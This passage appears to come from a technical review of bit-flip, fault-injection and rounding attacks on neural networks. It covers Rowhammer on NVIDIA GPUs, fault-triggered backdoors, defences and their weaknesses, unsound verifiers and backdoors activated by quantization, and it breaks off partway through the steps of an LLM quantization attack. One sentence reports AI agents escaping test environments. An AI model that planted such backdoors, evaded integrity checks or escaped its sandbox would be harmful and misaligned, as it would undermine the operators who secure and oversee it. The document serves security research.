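After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended switching on ECC for workstation and data-centre cards going back several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach.

A toy code shows how ECC works. Suppose the memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

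| Flips | 0000 becomes, for example | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0100 | Restores 0000, which is correct |
| 2 | 0110 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
| 3 | 0111 | "Restores" 1111, which is wrong, and reports a successful repair |

Real codes need far fewer extra bits. The A6000 protects each 16 bytes of data with one extra byte, with much the same result. The code repairs one flip and detects two, but it can treat three flips as one. The extra byte takes up 6.25% of the memory, and GPUHammer reports that ECC also slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% in tests. Some operators prefer to avoid these drawbacks. GPUBreach identifies two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

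Earlier attacks produced only a few flips per bank, so two in the same 16 bytes were very unlikely. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), also from the Toronto group, describes an attack that produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). On the A6000, about one bit in 75,000 flipped. Among the flips in 16 banks, the team found 387 pairs that ECC would detect but could not repair, and two triples that it would miss.

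They then repeated the attack on the A6000 with ECC switched on. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one silent error. In the silent error, as in the toy code, the card treated three flips as one repairable error and changed a fourth bit when it tried to repair it.

The detected errors are harmful too. Each one stops every program on the card until somebody resets the card, and the team could cause about one an hour. After nine errors in the same memory bank, which took less than 18 hours to produce, the card flagged itself as defective.

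The team gained root access in two ways with ECC on. The first used the silent error to repeat the GPUBreach method, which works with the IOMMU on. The second used detected errors, which was possible because the card keeps running programs for up to 10 milliseconds before it shuts them down. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions. This second method works only with the IOMMU off.

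The GPUThor team showed that the takeover worked with ECC on for only one card, an A6000. The other three cards were in cloud machines on which the team could not switch ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly says that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on. With ECC on, the team demonstrated crashes and takeovers but did not try to damage a model.

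NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. ECC alone is no longer enough, and updating the driver does not fully fix the problem.

Monitoring repaired errors should help, because an attack like GPUThor causes many repairable errors for each one that gets through. But Lin and colleagues warn that the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. They expect better protection from stronger error-correcting codes, or from memory that counts how often a program accesses each row, but both would require new hardware.

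### The memory in data-centre accelerators

The largest models run mostly on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. There is much less evidence of a threat to these accelerators. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, which has HBM2e. The same team's much stronger attack, GPUThor, also produced none on the HBM cards they tried, on cards with GDDR6X, or on newer cards with GDDR6.

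Despite these failures, bits in HBM2 can be flipped under laboratory conditions. Researchers have done this with special test boards, which control the memory chips directly, and measured how many accesses it takes. There is no known way to do it from an ordinary program. The A100 may have a different built-in defence that the tested attacks did not get past. It also has a further layer of ECC inside the memory chips, which could correct single flips before the data leaves the chip.

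In 2025, Lin and colleagues thought the newer H100 was safe because it has the same internal ECC, though they added that attacks that flip several bits at once might get past it. Such attacks have since got past similar protection in DDR5 processor memory.

The GPUThor paper argues that a takeover could still work on server cards such as the A100, because they use the same class of error correction and would misrepair three flips in the same way. This argument assumes three flips in one protected block, and the team has not produced even one flip on an A100. Server cards do handle detected errors better, since they can stop only the affected program instead of everything on the card.

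### Glitches on small devices

Cameras, sensors and other small devices often run neural networks on simple processors, and an attacker may be able to get hold of the device. Such an attacker doesn't need to run any code on it to cause errors. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) review about a decade of work on such attacks in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*.

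The first experiments used lasers. In 2018, a team aimed a laser at the 8-bit chip of an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist circuit board, and made the chip skip instructions in a neural network's activation functions. It took 5 to 15 faults to change the answer of a very small network, and larger networks were harder to affect. Lasers are precise, but the attacker has to open the chip's packaging and use specialised laboratory equipment.

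Disturbing the clock or the supply voltage is cheaper and leaves the chip intact. A 2022 attack targeted the final step of a classifier, where a loop turns each class's score into a probability. A brief clock glitch made the chip leave the loop after the first class. The other classes kept a probability of zero, so the network assigned every input to the first class. A later team did the same on a more modern 32-bit chip.

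Attackers can also succeed with electromagnetic pulses without knowing the target in detail. In an attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator for neural networks, 21% of pulses caused a wrong classification. Another study compared number formats under such pulses and found that 8-bit integers resisted a single fault better than floating-point numbers. This is consistent with the limit on how much flipping one bit can change an 8-bit integer weight.

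Most of these attacks just make the network fail. Hommes and colleagues use a fault as the trigger for a backdoor. Their attack has two stages:

1. Before the device is sold, the attacker tampers with the model, for instance somewhere in the supply chain. They train it to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in its feature map, the array of activations that a layer produces.
2. Once the device is in use, the attacker applies an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage glitch while the network is running. The fault creates that pattern, and the network gives the chosen answer.

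The researchers measured how a fault changes the numbers that particular instructions handle, then built the backdoor around a change they could reproduce. They demonstrated it on an ARM Cortex-M4, a chip common in small devices, with networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour images.

In ONEFLIP, the single-flip backdoor described earlier, the fault alters a weight and the trigger is part of the image. Hommes and colleagues instead alter the weights before the model is delivered and use the fault as the trigger, so the image can be completely ordinary, with nothing for detectors of suspicious inputs to find. They report that their backdoor evaded several standard detectors, and that a defender could adapt those detectors only by making strong assumptions about the fault. But the attacker needs access to both the model before delivery and the device afterwards. Someone who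 can plant a backdoor in a model could choose a visible trigger instead, which wouldn't require using a pulse generator next to the device.

### Which results come from real hardware

| Work | Where the errors occurred | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHammer | DDR3 processor memory | Corrupted weights | Weights known, model file readable |
| Chen and colleagues | DDR4 processor memory | Random guessing after 1.4 flips on average | Compiled model, structure known |
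| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Accuracy of 0.12% or less | ECC off, shared card, FP16 weights |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Control of the host's memory | ECC off, IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and A6000 | Root shell | ECC off, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Root shell, model accuracy of 0% | ECC off |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | Crashes and root access | Works with ECC on |
| Hommes and colleagues | ARM Cortex-M4 | Backdoor triggered by a fault | Tampered model, physical access |
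| *Terminal Brain Damage* | Simulated | Nearly half of 32-bit weights vulnerable | Any chosen bit can flip |
| Single flips in language and vision-language models (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated | One flip can corrupt some INT8 models | Any chosen bit can flip |
| Random flips in OPT-125M (Liu and Chen) | Simulated | Collapse in 5.2% of trials | Very high error rate |
| Groundhog attack on mixture-of-experts models | Simulated | Much longer answers | Any chosen bit can flip |

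Experiments on real hardware mostly show that an attacker can break a model or take over a machine. The evidence for subtler effects on language models comes largely from simulations, which usually assume that the attacker can flip whichever bits the search selects.

### How practical are these attacks?

Researchers who develop the attacks argue that the conditions they need are common. Cloud companies let customers take turns on one card to save money, and some leave ECC off. The attacks have also improved quickly. In a little over a year, the Toronto group went from eight bit flips on one card to hundreds of thousands per gigabyte, and from needing ECC off to working with it on.

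NVIDIA says the risk depends on the memory device, the platform and its settings, according to The Hacker News (2025). Tom's Hardware considered GPUHammer a problem for shared machines but not for home computers. TechSpot noted in 2025 that nobody was known to be exploiting it. Heise online points out that Google paid the GPUBreach team a reward of only $600, while a serious flaw in Chrome can earn $43,000, and concludes that Google does not consider the danger very high. However, the reward is weak evidence of the risk to anyone else, because a company sets rewards according to the risk to its own products.

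The sceptics have good reason to doubt attacks on another customer's model. These attacks need that customer's data to be in the same memory bank as the attacker's, which operators can prevent. NVIDIA offers a mode that gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and its confidential computing mode reserves whole cards for one customer. GPUHammer acknowledges that either mode would block the attack it describes.

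Isolation between customers is less effective at preventing a takeover of the machine, because GPUBreach and GPUThor need only a program that can run on the card, and the victim can be the card's sole user. The Next Web says such a program could come from a downloaded model, a software package used by a training script or an AI agent in a sandbox. It adds that AI agents had already escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 without using a hardware flaw.

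Attackers who control the machine have little reason to flip bits in a few carefully chosen weights, because they can copy the model, replace it or change the software around it. Searching for the smallest set of flips therefore matters most when attackers can use Rowhammer to change the weights but cannot take over the machine. It also matters when they can cause only a few errors, as on the small devices above.

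According to The Next Web, the GPUThor team plans to publish its code on 15 November 2026. Other researchers should then be able to test it on cards that the team did not have.

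## How well can stored weights be protected?

Error-correcting memory can't stop every attack, so researchers have also tried to protect the model itself. Some defences detect changed weights, some limit the harm a change can do, and some hide the bits an attacker would want to flip. Researchers have mostly tested these defences by changing bits in software.

### Checking the weights for changes

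A checksum is a short number computed from a longer list of numbers. The defender computes checksums of the correct weights, stores them somewhere safe and later recomputes them from the weights in use. If the results differ, the weights have changed.

According to *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), the defence HASHTAG uses hashes to check the layers most vulnerable to bit flips while the model is in use. A hash is a kind of checksum that rarely gives two different inputs the same value. RADAR, another defence, divides each layer's weights into groups and stores a two-bit checksum for each group. With 512 weights per group, the checksums take up 0.049% as much space as the model.

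The defender has to keep checking the copy of the weights in memory, because Rowhammer changes that copy after the model has loaded. A check at load time happens too early to catch the change, and rechecking the file on disk would find nothing because the file stays intact.

Measurements by Liu and Chen suggest how much time checks at different intervals would add. They ran RADAR on every pass through Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on an NVIDIA H200 card. When the model was writing one token for each of eight texts, the check added about 44 milliseconds, an increase of 123%. The check took about as long when the model was reading eight long prompts, but the increase was only 4.4% because reading them already took almost a second.

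At that speed, one check per second would slow the model by about 4%, and one per minute by less than 0.1%. But in the minute between checks, the model could write about 13,000 tokens with corrupted weights. That delay may be acceptable if the attack only makes answers longer. A backdoor may need only one triggered input, which the attacker can send right after the flip, so even a check every second could come too late.

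An attacker who knows about the checksums can also try to keep them unchanged. A two-bit checksum has only four possible values, so many changes leave it the same. Liu and Chen flipped a bit that is enough on its own to ruin OPT-125M, then flipped a second bit in the same group to restore the checksum. RADAR did not detect the change, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to about 2,470. A long cryptographic hash would prevent this, but usually takes more computation. The defender must also protect the stored checksums, which Liu and Chen assumed the attacker could not alter.

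Detecting a change doesn't repair it, so RADAR disables the affected group of weights. This can work if there are few errors, but when Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of all bits at random, the average group contained 1.2 flipped bits. RADAR therefore disabled weights throughout the models, and all four failed in every trial. Without any defence, none of them failed in more than 3.4% of trials.

In NeuroPots, the defender makes some neurons so sensitive that an attacker who ranks bits by their gradients will probably target them. The defender then only has to check these decoys, and restores weights from a clean copy in a protected area of the processor. According to figures collected by Yan and colleagues, NeuroPots stopped 93.3% of an attack, increased running time by 9.7% and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

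An attacker who knows which neurons are decoys can avoid them. Decoys also offer little protection against someone who flips bits by trial and error, as the GPUHammer team did. Yan and colleagues did not test HASHTAG or NeuroPots against an attacker who knows the defence.

### Limiting what a flip can do

Clipping is a simple way to limit damage. It moves any value outside its normal range back to the nearest end of that range. This would catch a weight that jumped from 0.75 to 49,152, but it would not stop the false-answer attack of Guo and colleagues, which uses only bit flips that keep each weight within its layer's existing range.

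Developers can also train a network whose weights take only two values. If those values are 0.1 and −0.1, a bit flip changes a weight by 0.2, whereas flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight with a step of 0.01 changes it by 1.28. BIN restricts only some of the weights to two values, while RA-BNN restricts the activations as well as the weights. Aegis adds extra exits to a network and picks one at random for each input, so an attacker can't tell which layers will produce the answer.

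In *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), Duan, Bai and Yang re-ran all three defences and found much larger accuracy losses than Yan and colleagues list. The table compares both sets of figures for ResNet-32, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. TBT is an attack that plants a backdoor by flipping bits.

| Defence | TBT success rate, from Yan and colleagues | Accuracy lost, from Yan and colleagues | Accuracy lost, re-run by Duan and colleagues |
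|---|---|---|---|
| BIN | 94.8% | 2.26 points | 10.17 points |
| RA-BNN | 74.5% | 1.71 points | 7.67 points |
| Aegis | 19.9% | 1.26 points | 17.20 points |

Both teams were comparing these defences with one of their own. A team has less reason to find the best settings for a rival's method, so the defences' true drawbacks may be smaller than those measured in the re-runs. Neither team tested the three against an attacker who had adapted to them. Even without such an attacker, BIN and RA-BNN did little to stop this backdoor attack, although a single flip can't change their weights by much.

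### Rotating the weights

A bit flip in a weight does more harm when that weight multiplies a large activation. Liu and Chen's defence, Rotated Robustness, therefore spreads each large activation over many weights.

Suppose two activations are 6 and 0.2 and their weights are 0.05 and 0.35. The output is 6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.37. Rotating a pair of numbers (a, b) by 45 degrees gives

((a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2)

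This turns the activations into 4.38 and −4.10 and the weights into 0.283 and 0.212. The output is now 4.38 × 0.283 − 4.10 × 0.212, which is still 0.37. In matrix form, with activations X and weights W,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where Q is the rotation and Qᵀ is its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Q is orthogonal, which means that QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so inserting it changes nothing.

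The effect of a bit flip does change. If the weights are in INT8 with a step of 0.01, flipping the top bit of either weight changes it by 1.28.

| Weight whose top bit flips | Error in the output without rotation | Error with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.68 | 5.61 |
| Second | 0.26 | 5.25 |

Spreading the activation over only two weights reduces the worst error by about a quarter but makes the other error much larger. Spreading it over more weights helps much more. An activation of 6 spread evenly over 512 positions contributes 6/√512, or about 0.27, to each position, and therefore about 0.34 to the error from one flip.

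The full method has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the largest size that each activation reaches.
2. Sort the activations by that size and plan several rounds of mixing in pairs, with more rounds for the larger ones. Each round doubles the number of positions that an activation is spread over and divides its contribution to each by √2.
3. Apply the matching rotation to the weights, round them to INT8 again and store them.
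4. When the model is in use, rotate the activations before each multiplication.

The output is exactly the same until the rounding in step 3. In the example, the rotated weights round to 0.28 and 0.21, which changes the output from 0.37 to about 0.366.

The table shows Liu and Chen's results for Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a perplexity above 100 as a failure. FaR, an earlier defence, rewires sensitive connections so that other connections share their role. "Plain rotation", which developers already use to make quantized models more accurate, mixes all activations equally.

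| Defence | Failures in 1,000 trials with random flips | Bits needed to recreate one critical flip | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time to write a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1 | – | – |
| RADAR | 100% | 2 | 4.4% | 123.0% |
| FaR | 0% | 6 | 433.6% | 117.8% |
| Plain rotation | 0% | 12,341 | 22.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotated Robustness | 0% | 6,133 | 6.1% | 4.8% |

The times for FaR and RADAR come from Liu and Chen's own versions for this card. The original developers designed both methods for other hardware.

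The other three models in the random test failed in only 0.1% or 0.2% of trials without protection, so the absence of failures in 1,000 protected trials is weak evidence that the protection works. Their worst perplexities are better evidence, because they fell from between 153 and 934 without protection to between 6 and 16 with Rotated Robustness.

Liu and Chen also ran progressive bit search on eight language models, recomputing the gradients on the protected weights after every flip. Without protection, each model's perplexity rose above 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With Rotated Robustness, six of the eight were still below that level after 100 flips. OPT-125M passed it after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99.

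The table's figure of 6,133 bits overstates the protection against an attacker who knows the rotation. It counts the bits that must change to recreate one particular error, but an attacker can look for a different error that may need fewer changes. By the same measure, OPT-125M required 1,906 changed bits, yet progressive bit search broke it with 79. Liu and Chen acknowledge that they have not established the minimum number of changed bits an attack needs.

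Much of the benefit seems to come simply from rotating the weights. Plain rotation did about as well as Rotated Robustness on the five larger models, though not on the three smallest. Developers who rotate their models for quantization may therefore already have much of this protection. On larger models, the main advantage of Rotated Robustness is that it adds less time than plain rotation when the model reads a prompt.

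It protects only the INT8 weights of a model's linear layers, which do most of the multiplying. It does not protect the scale factors or the normalization weights, and Abumandour and colleagues attacked language models through the normalization weights.

### Moving the sensitive bits

ObfusBFA changes where a model's weights sit in memory without changing their values. It inserts layers that pass their input on unchanged, and neurons whose weights are all zero. These additions don't affect the output, but they shift everything stored after them. An attacker who used a public copy of the model to work out which bits to flip will then flip the wrong ones.

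The software first searches for vulnerable bits and inserts a random number of dummy elements near them. It then searches again, and repeats the process if any previously vulnerable address is still vulnerable.

In Yan and colleagues' tests, ten bit flips reduced the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-50 from 75.84% to 0.10%. With ObfusBFA, its accuracy stayed at 75.85%. In five networks, the defence reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from more than 99% to between 0.1% and 21.4%. It increased running time by 6.6% on a smaller network, ResNet-20.

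Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the random numbers. This attacker flipped the bits within up to 11 positions on either side of each original target. Accuracy mostly changed little, although ResNet-32's fell from 84.4% before any attack to between 75% and 77%. But the test was weak, because the target can move much further than 11 positions. In a layer with 64 input channels and 3 by 3 kernels, one dummy neuron adds 576 weights. An attacker would do better to try shifts that match whole neurons.

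The defence also depends on keeping the new layout secret. An attacker who can read the card's memory, as the GPUBreach team did, could find the weights again. Yan and colleagues suggest changing the layout every ten minutes because Rowhammer can take "multiple hours", but they also say that flipping the bits may take only dozens of seconds. The shorter time fits GPUHammer, which took about 36 seconds per attempt. Ten minutes is therefore too long if the attacker learns the layout soon after a change.

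Moving the bits turns a targeted attack into a random one, which helps only if random flips are mostly harmless. They usually are for 8-bit weights but not for FP16 weights, which GPUHammer attacked successfully by trial and error.

### Protecting compiled code

Chen and colleagues, who had shown how to attack a compiled model's instructions, also developed a defence called BitShield. It monitors gradients while the program runs and stops the program if they leave an expected range. A checksum protects the monitoring code itself. According to Yan and colleagues, BitShield stopped 97.9% of attacks on a compiled ResNet-50 and increased running time by 8.22%. They add that it can't protect quantized models, because it needs gradients that those models can't supply.

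ObfusBFA can also protect code by inserting instructions that do nothing. These shift the positions of the jump instructions, which decide what the program does next. Few jumps are dangerous if reversed. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic, while running ResNet-50. Only 85 reversals lowered the model's accuracy, and another 148 made the program crash or time out.

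With the dummy instructions in place, flipping the bits at the dangerous addresses no longer reduced accuracy. The change in running time in the OpenBLAS tests ranged from a 13% decrease to a 5% increase. When the attacker also flipped nearby bits, the program crashed or timed out more often, but its accuracy did not fall. So this defence can prevent wrong answers, but an attacker may still be able to interrupt the service.

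Yan and colleagues did not test BitShield against an attacker who knows how it works. They ran their own code defence on ordinary processors, so it remains untested against attacks on graphics-card libraries, such as the GPUBreach team's.

### One defence for several kinds of attack

Most of these defences assume that the attacker flips a few bits. An attacker who can edit the model file has other options, such as changing all the weights slightly or altering whole channels together. Duan and colleagues designed PARDEF to handle all three. It combines three methods:

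- A secret key determines how to reorder and rescale the channels. The network computes the same function, but an attacker can't easily tell which channel is which.
- An error-correcting code protects the stored 8-bit weights. When the model loads, the software repairs the errors it can and stops loading if it finds others.
- The network processes each input five times with slight random noise in its weights and averages the results. If the two top labels are close, it runs 25 times and takes a vote.

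The table shows how often each attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacker in the last column knew all three methods but not the secret key. The ranges cover two image networks on three datasets.

| Attack | No defence | PARDEF |
|---|---|---|
| A few bit flips | 70.6–84.5% | 41.9–50.0% |
| Changes to whole channels | 80.1–93.4% | 49.3–69.7% |
| Small changes to many weights | 20.4–59.1% | 9.8–24.4% |

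PARDEF makes all three attacks less effective but still leaves many answers wrong. In one case, it reduced the success rate of small changes to the weights of VGG16 on CIFAR-100 only from 25.7% to 24.4%.

The results for bit flips are also hard to reconcile with how the defence should work. In a separate test with 50 flips, the error-correcting code repaired 64% to 70% of the damaged blocks and detected errors it couldn't repair in nearly all the rest. Detecting such an error is supposed to stop the model from loading, so it shouldn't be able to give wrong answers.

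PARDEF reduced accuracy on unmodified images by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points and increased the typical time per input by up to 7%. If every input needed the 25-run vote, the network would take about four times as long, which an attacker could exploit to slow the service down.

PARDEF repairs weights only when they are loaded, and Duan and colleagues exclude later changes in memory. It therefore addresses tampering with stored files rather than Rowhammer attacks on a running model. An operator who only needs to detect changes to a file can compare its cryptographic hash with a trusted value, without reducing the model's accuracy.

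### Proving that no flip changes the answer

A defence that survives one attack may fail against another. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that no attack within certain limits can succeed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present a tool that tries to prove that a network's answer stays correct for a given range of inputs if an attacker flips up to four bits in any one weight or bias.

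The tool starts with a fast approximate check. A 4-bit weight stored as −1 can become 7, −5, −3 or −2 after one flip. The tool groups these values into ranges instead of testing each one, then calculates how low or high each output score could go. If the correct label always scores highest, that weight is safe. If the ranges are too wide to show this, the tool divides them and tries again. For 8-bit networks, this took about 15 hours of computation, compared with 488 hours for testing each value separately.

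For weights that remain undecided, the tool translates the question into an exact optimisation problem. Solving this problem either proves that no flip changes the answer or finds one that does, but this can take a long time.

Zhang and colleagues used a verification tool to test six small 8-bit networks that read handwritten digits, each on 20 unmodified images. In 51 of the 120 cases, the tool proved that no single bit flip could change the answer. In the other 69, it found one that did. Networks for avoiding aircraft collisions did worse. The tool found a damaging change in 133 of 165 cases, proved 14 safe and ran out of time on the other 18.

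The results were better for two larger digit networks, one with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and the other with five. On unmodified images, the tool proved 239 of 240 cases safe. When the proof also had to cover the widest range of changes to the image, many cases were still undecided after an hour.

The five-layer network has about 119,000 weights, roughly a hundredth as many as ResNet-18, and was the largest on which Zhang and colleagues used the exact method. They ran the approximate check on networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons, but only for a sample of the weights.

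The proofs hold even against an attacker who knows everything about the network, but only if the attacker changes a single weight or bias. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on several weights or biases to future work, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each additional change. The five-layer network already has about 7 billion pairs of weights, and the attack that plants false answers in language models changes up to 14 weights.

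## Can ordinary rounding be turned into an attack?

The attacks in this section rely on small differences that arise in normal use, when a computer rounds a sum, stores weights in fewer bits or compiles a model. They need no flipped bits or faulty hardware. Error-correcting memory and checksums can't detect them, because every stored number is what the model's publisher intended.

### Images wrongly proved safe

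Verifiers are tools that try to prove that no allowed change to an input alters a network's answer. Most treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network rounds after every operation. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct label's score beats every other label's by at least 0.0000002 for every allowed version of an image. If rounding can shift that lead by 0.0000005, the network may misclassify one of those versions.

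Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed a method for finding such images. They used MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, which is meant to either prove an image safe or produce a counterexample. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken an ordinary image until the verifier only just declares it safe.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed version of the darkened image on which the correct label has the smallest lead.
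3. Make tiny random changes to that version, keeping those that reduce the lead, until the network gives a wrong answer.

They tried this on 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images, using five of the ways that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, can compute the layers of an image network. This made 320 cases. In 82 of them, the network misclassified an image that the verifier had ruled out as a counterexample. The attack worked in 16 of the 160 MNIST cases and 66 of the 160 CIFAR-10 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the most vulnerable, and the attack worked in half of its cases.

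These images lie extremely close to the limit of what the verifier can prove, and an ordinary photograph rarely would. CROWN, a verifier whose more cautious estimates leave room for rounding errors, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the darkened ones.

That caution did not help when the attacker could also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which, with exact arithmetic, one label's score is always 0 and the other's is always 0.0000001. CROWN declared it safe. But rounding errors could lift the first score above the second, and Jia and Rinard found inputs where this happened with all five PyTorch methods.

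One tempting precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example by verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming safety only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody knows whether the margin is large enough without calculating the rounding error. The proof has to include that calculation and show, for every allowed input, that

lead in exact arithmetic > largest possible rounding error in the lead

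The verifier must also allow for its own rounding, by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Such a bound holds only for a particular way of computing the network, so a proof for one PyTorch method may not hold for another.

Their other remedy is to quantize the network so coarsely that rounding errors can be removed. If every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the error never exceeds 0.004, a computed value of 0.233 means the correct sum is 0.23. The software can round it to 0.23 and continue without error.

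### Rounding in other guarantees

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, has a similar problem. The proof of its guarantee relies on the noisy copies of two similar images overlapping heavily, and rounding can prevent this. Suppose a computer could add noise only in multiples of 0.1. Noisy copies of a pixel with value 0 would have values such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, while those of a pixel with value 0.05 would have values such as 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The two sets never overlap, so a network could give one label to every copy in the first set and another to every copy in the second. Both votes would be unanimous, so the method would guarantee each label against large changes to the image, even though changing the pixel by 0.05 would change the label.

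Real floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced, but *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) concludes that the usual procedure is unsound for them too. It warns that a malicious company could produce fake certificates for a test set it knew in advance. The paper gives a corrected procedure, which adds almost no computation for images because their pixels already have a limited set of values.

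*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks on several kinds of guarantee, including randomized smoothing. Rounding can make the certified radius slightly larger than the true one, and the attacks search for adversarial examples between the two. The proposed remedy is interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each result instead of a single rounded number. The team demonstrated this remedy on linear models and exact verification. At the time, they knew of no deployed system that relied on such guarantees.

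Guarantees based on Lipschitz constants might seem safer, because they overestimate how far an error can grow and so leave a large margin. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier whose code had been formally verified. For three ordinary image networks, a search found no test image with a false certificate at the standard perturbation sizes, because rounding errors were too small to matter.

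The result changed when Murray altered the weights. The altered networks add a constant of a million or more to every activation in the last hidden layer, then cancel it in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. In FP32, adding 1,000,000 to a value near 1 and then subtracting it can leave an error of about 0.03, roughly 500,000 times the largest error from rounding the value directly.

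The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before the change. The certifier declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images safe, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. The same change produced 204 false certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. The true counts could be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

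Murray's own certifier accepts an image only if

lead > L × ε + largest possible rounding error

where ε is the length of the largest allowed perturbation and L limits how quickly the lead can shrink as the input changes. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard perturbation sizes. An accuracy test would not have revealed the alteration.

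The stricter test also rejects some images that are safe. On MNIST, the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified fell only slightly, from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the network's actual rounding errors in advance raised it to 27.52%. For networks that run in FP16, the possible rounding error is so large that the certifier accepts no images.

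### Backdoors triggered by the computing environment

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose answers depend on the software and hardware that run them. Their simplest trigger is the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The expression 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right in a 32-bit format (FP32), because FP32 can't represent 16,777,217. It gives 1 in a 64-bit format. A network can use the result to switch between normal and malicious behaviour. One of the team's digit-recognition networks was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

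Other triggers depend on the order of additions. One network running in PyTorch on a graphics card scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. The batch size changed the order in which the software added the numbers.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verification methods on 100 images. A method that covered every possible way of running the networks would have declared none of the images safe. All eight missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the three triggered by the order of operations. They missed the precision backdoor because the network was verified in one precision and run in another. The failure on the order backdoor is more theoretical, because that backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight environments the team tried.

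Testing the network's accuracy in the environment where it will run would expose any of these backdoors that activates there, but it could miss a subtler one that changes only a few answers. To rule out subtler backdoors, a verifier must use the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the deployed network. This is feasible if those details are fixed. If the order can vary, the verifier has to account for the worst possible order, and the researchers suspect that no efficient method can always find it.

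Most current verifiers are therefore not sound for networks as people run them. According to Murray, several leading tools, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray counts DeepZ and DeepPoly as sound for floating-point networks, but Szász and colleagues misled both. The two findings are compatible because a tool can be sound for one precision and order of additions but not for another.

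A tool that accounts for rounding can also end up verifying very little. The 32-bit version of DeepPoly for graphics cards verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison. Murray's certifier did much better, but Murray tested it only on fairly small networks of a simple type. Its theory does not yet cover specialised hardware or software that merges several operations into one.

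### Models that turn malicious when quantized

Quantization rounds much more coarsely than ordinary arithmetic, so it gives an attacker more room. With a grid step of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Two different full-precision models can therefore have the same quantized form.

Suppose a network with two weights approves a request if its output is below 0.5. The weights are 0.34 and −0.16, and the inputs are 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.52, so the network refuses the request. Quantization rounds the weights to 0.3 and −0.2. The output becomes 0.4, and the network approves the request. Each weight moved by only 0.04, but both changes lowered the output. In a large model, an attacker can make the rounding errors in many weights push the output in the same direction, much as an adversarial example does with small changes to many pixels.

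Researchers first built such backdoors into image networks. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated one of these attacks, in which a trigger in the image works only after quantization. At full precision, the network classified about 83% of ordinary images correctly. In the 8-bit version, the trigger made the network output the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time.

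Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended the idea to language models. The attacker publishes a full-precision model and has no control over what users do with it. In outline, the attack has three stages:

1. Train the model to behave maliciously, so that its quantized version is malicious too.
2. For each weight, work out the range of values that would round to the same quantized value.
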